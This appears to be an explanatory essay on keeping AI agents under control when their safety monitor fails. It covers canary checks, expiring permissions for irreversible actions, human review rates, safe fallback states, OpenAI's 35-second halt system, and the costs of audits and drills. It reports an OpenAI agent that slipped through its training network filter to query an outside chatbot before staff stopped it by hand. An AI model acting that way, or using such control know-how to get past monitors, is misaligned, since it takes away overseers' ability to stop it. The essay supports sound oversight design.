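**Detecting the loss.** A lack of alerts could mean that the monitor has failed or that the agents have done nothing wrong. So every few minutes, the firm's software sends the monitor a fake command that it should block. If the monitor approves the command or doesn't answer within 30 seconds, the software treats the monitor as lost. This test can also catch a monitor that still answers promptly but has become worse at blocking bad commands.

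**Stopping irreversible actions.** The firm has a list of actions it can't undo, such as deleting data without a backup, paying money, emailing customers and releasing code. To take one of these actions, an agent needs a permission that expires after a few minutes and that only a working monitor can renew. The permissions therefore lapse at about 2:10, even though everyone is asleep. An agent that is halfway through moving a database first finishes or reverses that step, because leaving the database half-moved could be worse.

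**Allowing limited work.** In the morning, three employees who have kept in practice start reviewing. Together they can read a quarter of the actions the agents normally take. So the firm runs the agents at half speed, only on tasks it can undo, and holds a random half of their actions until a reviewer has read them.

At half speed, the agents would attempt 12.5 damaging actions a month instead of 25. If the three employees read half of the actions and catch 60 percent of the damaging ones they read, as the old reviewers did, they stop 30 percent of the total and 8.75 a month get through. That is slightly below the never-had level of 10, though the firm also gets only half the work. If the employees are out of practice and catch 40 percent, exactly 10 get through. If they catch less than that, the firm is above the never-had level even at half speed.

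Random reading is much weaker against a single disastrous action. The three employees would miss it 70 percent of the time, so the firm has to block irreversible actions first.

**Restoring or shutting down.** If the monitor comes back, the firm tests it on known bad commands, then returns the agents' permissions, starting with the least dangerous ones. Someone also reviews what the agents did in the gap. If the monitor is still missing after five working days, the firm finishes or reverses open tasks, cancels the agents' credentials and shuts them down. It should set this deadline beforehand, because otherwise a temporary arrangement could run for months while three tired people read less and less carefully.

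### When an abrupt halt is dangerous

Pausing a coding agent rarely hurts anyone, but a driverless car that stops suddenly on a motorway may well cause a crash. Engineers therefore plan for a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that the car reaches after dealing with the traffic around it.

Even a fallback meant to be safe can cause harm. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over is usually safer than blocking a lane, but in this case staying still would have been much better.

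Human backup can fail if too many machines need it at once. A power cut in December 2025 knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm. According to Waymo, a surge of these requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion.

When a hospital loses an AI system, the safest response depends on what the system was doing. If it sorted scans by urgency, staff can go back to reading them in order of arrival and ask doctors to flag emergencies. If it adjusted a drug pump, stopping the pump could kill the patient, while holding the last safe dose and sounding an alarm gives a nurse time to take over. For each use, the designer has to find a state that stays safe for a while without further decisions.

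A safeguard can itself cause a dangerous halt. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and some hospitals postponed operations. Carlucci and colleagues count it as unsafe to shut down a normally working AI, or to shut down a harmful one too late.

### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

OpenAI had trouble stopping one of its agents on 20 September 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026), the agent found a gap in the network filter around its training environment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

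In November OpenAI described a system meant to prevent such delays. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system tracks every computing job that runs a model in the company's research, including training and evaluation. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that jobs stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

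The 35 seconds start when someone decides to stop the agent. If the employee in September had made that decision on acknowledging the alert, and the system had worked, the agent would have stopped less than 16 minutes after its first successful question, instead of about 2 hours and 40 minutes after it. An automatic stop triggered by the alert would have cut this to less than 13 minutes. Nearly all of that time would be the 12 minutes before the alert, so a faster switch would make almost no difference.

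Someone also needs the authority to make the decision. Carlucci and colleagues found that AI developers' published policies identify a role that can expand the use of a model before a full audit, but none that can restrict it. The developers may have given someone that power privately, but if they haven't, an employee who sees an alert at night may spend the first hour looking for a manager who can act on it.

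Control Room fails closed, meaning that model output also stops if Control Room goes down. This is sensible for research, where a stoppage mainly wastes time and computing. It would be a much worse choice for a model that hospitals were using. OpenAI's description covers only its research infrastructure.

American politicians have proposed shutdown switches with wider reach. The Next Web reports that a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Homeland Security secretary order a dangerous AI system slowed or shut down, while one from Senator John Kennedy would leave the switch with the companies. Experts doubt that a switch would be enough. Large models run across many data centres, in systems built to survive any single fault, and the developer may not control all of the centres.

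### Who pays for protection that sits idle?

All of this costs money every day, though it is rarely needed. Monitoring alone can be expensive. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20 percent to computing during development. A second monitor that ran all the time and used as much computing would raise that to 40 percent. A manager who needs to cut a budget will notice that nobody has used the backup in three years and may cut it, as governments cut malaria control when cases became rare.

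A firm can keep backups ready at lower cost by training people who already have other jobs. Suppose that losing the monitor would cost the software firm $240,000 more if nobody were ready to take over. Three full-time reserve reviewers at $100,000 a year each would be worth paying for only if the firm lost its monitor more often than about once every ten months. If three of its programmers instead practised for one day a month, at a cost of perhaps $18,000 a year, the training would be worth paying for if the firm lost its monitor more often than about once every 13 years.

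Drills help protect even this small budget. The firm could switch off its monitor for an hour without warning the staff, while still blocking irreversible actions, and record how long people take to notice and how many planted faults they catch. If the catch rate fell from 60 to 35 percent, a manager who wanted to cut the practice days would have to explain the drop. Without drills, the manager could justify the cut by pointing to three years without an incident. Netflix has used a version of this idea since about 2011. Its Chaos Monkey program shuts down the company's servers at random during working hours, so engineers have to build services that survive the loss.

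Drills can also mislead, because a firm may announce them in advance, hold them at the quietest hour or stop before anyone gets tired. An hour-long drill can't show what would happen in the third week of an outage. There is little direct evidence that drills reduce the harm from losing an AI, so the case for them rests mainly on experience with other technology.

Legal duties can keep firms from cutting their backups to compete. DORA already requires financial firms to test their exit plans. The Next Web reports that California's governor issued an executive order in September 2026 directing state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works. CPO Magazine reports that an Illinois bill requires an annual outside audit of AI developers' security safeguards.

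However, an annual audit can confirm that a company has a monitor and a written plan for losing it, yet miss that the people named in the plan have left or can no longer do the work. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that developers regularly report figures such as the time from alert to intervention, the amount of AI-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to security rules. Developers would publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence. If the amount of code per reviewer doubled in a year, the auditor would know that the human backup was getting weaker before anyone had to rely on it.
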